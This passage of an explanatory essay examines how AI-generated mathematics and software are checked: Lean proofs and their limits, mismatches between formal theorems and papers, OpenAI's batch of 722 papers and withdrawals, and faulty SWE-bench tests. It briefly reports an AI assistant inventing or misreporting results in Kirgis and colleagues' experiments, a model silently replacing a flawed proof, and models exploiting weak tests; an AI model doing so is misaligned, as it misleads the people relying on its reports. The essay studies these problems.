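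The authors knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. A second run on the data question, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar weaknesses, so the first model was probably not the only cause. Still, the study covered only two questions, and both models now have successors.

### What a Lean proof guarantees

In mathematics, software can check a proof more reliably than any reviewer. In Lean, the author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, the accepted axioms and earlier steps. If the kernel accepts the proof, and the author has added no axioms and left no gaps marked "sorry" (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof), the formal theorem follows from the accepted axioms. The reader doesn't need to trust the author, however long the proof is.

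Some proofs are now far too long to read. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that on 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. He released it as a Lean file of reportedly about 17 million lines.

A person still has to check that the formal theorem matches the claim in the paper's title. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose an AI system writes a paper called "A proof of Goldbach's conjecture", but the theorem in the Lean file is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two odd numbers. This is trivially true, because every such number equals 1 plus the odd number just before it. Lean would accept the proof even though it doesn't prove Goldbach's conjecture.

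Most people could spot the swap between "prime" and "odd", but in research mathematics the difference may lie in a definition several files away. Specialists make such mistakes even when they are trying to avoid them. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 formal theorems that researchers wrote by hand and then reviewed. AI systems compared these theorems with the original papers and found mistakes in 11, which the researchers confirmed and fixed. In another seven cases, the published paper had left out an assumption that the theorem needed to be true. The dataset paper also reports 511 corrections to a collection of 3,604 formal conjectures.

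Software can make the comparison easier. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that lists each assumption in the Lean theorem beside the matching phrase in the paper, so that an author can confirm them one at a time. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) has a language model judge whether the theorem matches the paper, a judgment that the kernel's guarantee does not cover. The model gave the right status to about 92% of 98 definitions and results, so a person would still have to look for the 8% it got wrong.

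A formal proof can be correct even when the written proof it is supposed to translate is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true, but the proof claimed that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². Anyone can see that this is wrong by setting x to 0, which makes the first expression 1 and the second −1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the model wrote a different, correct proof, which Lean accepted. A reader who took Lean's acceptance as confirmation of the written proof would have missed the error.

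In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, and published a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches between the two. One estimate in the paper required a function to have four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version required five, which makes the Lean result weaker. Another estimate differed in both content and proof.

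One document has a four where the other has a five, but noticing this inconsistency took mathematicians who could read both and see that the two passages were meant to say the same thing. The mismatch doesn't show that either proof is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that it does. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

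Lean also cannot check whether a result is new or important. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that were already in the literature, which even flawless Lean proofs of all ten would not have revealed.

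### Mathematics papers without a formal proof

OpenAI published 722 papers on 6 October, and fewer than half of their main results came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the other results might contain errors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct claims or fix a citation. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. OpenAI credited an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, whereas Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credited outside experts. Either way, any review OpenAI did before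 publication had missed the error.

A wrong sign breaks the rules of algebra, so in principle a coherence check can find it, but only someone who can follow the surrounding argument could run that check. A lay reader is in the same position as someone who doesn't know that "nephrotoxic" means harmful to the kidneys.

OpenAI's checks may have missed other errors. Liu reports that OSVerify, a checking program built by a group he belongs to, examined eleven OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in each that OpenAI's own model had missed. In OSVerify, one AI agent flags possible errors and another tests whether they are real. But the second agent can also be wrong, Liu has an interest in the program's success, and eleven papers can't establish an error rate for all 722.

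Liu also describes a number theory paper by his own circle that three leading AI systems checked over 12 rounds without finding an error. OSVerify then found an error, using a model older than one of those three.

An AI reviewer's objection can be just as hard to interpret. The mathematician writing in Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the most prominent results, and the model called it "a serious hallucination". If the paper has no Lean proof, a lay reader can't tell whether the paper or the reviewer is wrong.

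Specialists also find this work slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the papers in his area, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Earlier in 2026, in a project called First Proof, mathematicians set AI systems ten problems from their unpublished research. Liu reports that experts judged about five of the solutions from an OpenAI model correct. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told Scientific American, in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, that the answers were difficult to check because mathematicians were not used to looking for errors that nobody who understood the terms would make.

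### Tests that rejected correct programs

Programmers can check software mechanically by writing tests, which run a program and compare what it does with what it should do. Unlike Lean's kernel, a test is only as reliable as the programmer's idea of the right behaviour.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that AI companies used for years to compare their models. A model's solution counted as correct if it passed the tests attached to the problem. Professional developers had screened the set in 2024 to remove unfair problems. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had faulty tests that rejected correct programs.

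Some tests required details that were missing from the problem description. Suppose a program is supposed to convert pounds to kilograms, and the test only accepts a function named "to_kg", a name not given in the description. A correct function named "convert" would fail. A reader who knew some programming but nothing about the project could find this fault by comparing the test with the description. The developers who screened the problems had missed such faults, and for about 18 months anyone who looked only at the scores would have blamed the models.

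The audit covered problems that models often failed, so it was much less likely to find tests that accept wrong programs, which are the more dangerous fault for someone relying on the software. A model that exploits a weak test appears to succeed, so nobody has an obvious reason to investigate.

### The errors nobody noticed

Coherence checks played a small part in these discoveries. Failed searches exposed the court cases and most of the false references, while Rudge, Bloom and the authors in Kirgis and colleagues' study recognised problems from what they already knew. It took specialists or AI systems to find inconsistencies such as the sign error and the one in the Navier–Stokes estimates.

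These cases include only errors that somebody noticed and made public, so they don't show that invented citations are the most common AI error or that coherence checks rarely work. Suppose that 1,000 AI-written medical reports include 100 with an invented citation and 100 with a dangerous dose. If readers find and publicize 60 of the invented citations, and pharmacists do the same for 5 of the dangerous doses, citations will make up 92% of the publicly known errors, even though the two kinds were equally common.

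The growing number of court decisions is also hard to interpret. Charlotin, quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, says the database does not track the "necessarily wider" universe of false citations. A case enters it only if a court writes about the problem. The total could rise because lawyers cite more invented cases, opponents check more citations, or judges mention false ones more often.

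Naito gives a formula for how many errors an institution sees. If people submit V documents, each with a probability p of containing an error, and reviewers detect a share d of the errors, the institution sees Vpd errors and misses Vp(1 − d). With 1,000 filings, a 10% error rate and a 50% detection rate, a court sees 50 errors and misses 50. If the number of filings doubles and overworked staff detect only 25% of the errors, the court misses 150 but still sees 50, so it can't tell from its own count that errors have increased.

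The record also leaves out errors that people or AI systems corrected before publication, which may include many contradictions. The logs from Kirgis and colleagues' experiments are a rare record of such corrections. In five instances, an AI assistant invented or misreported a result, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught the error before it reached the final paper.

Researchers can avoid part of this bias by running the same check on every document in a collection, as they did with GRIM and statcheck in psychology. The scans of conference papers checked references this way. But a scan finds only the kind of error it is designed to detect, so a search for false citations would not reveal the dangerous kidney dose or the missing liver test.
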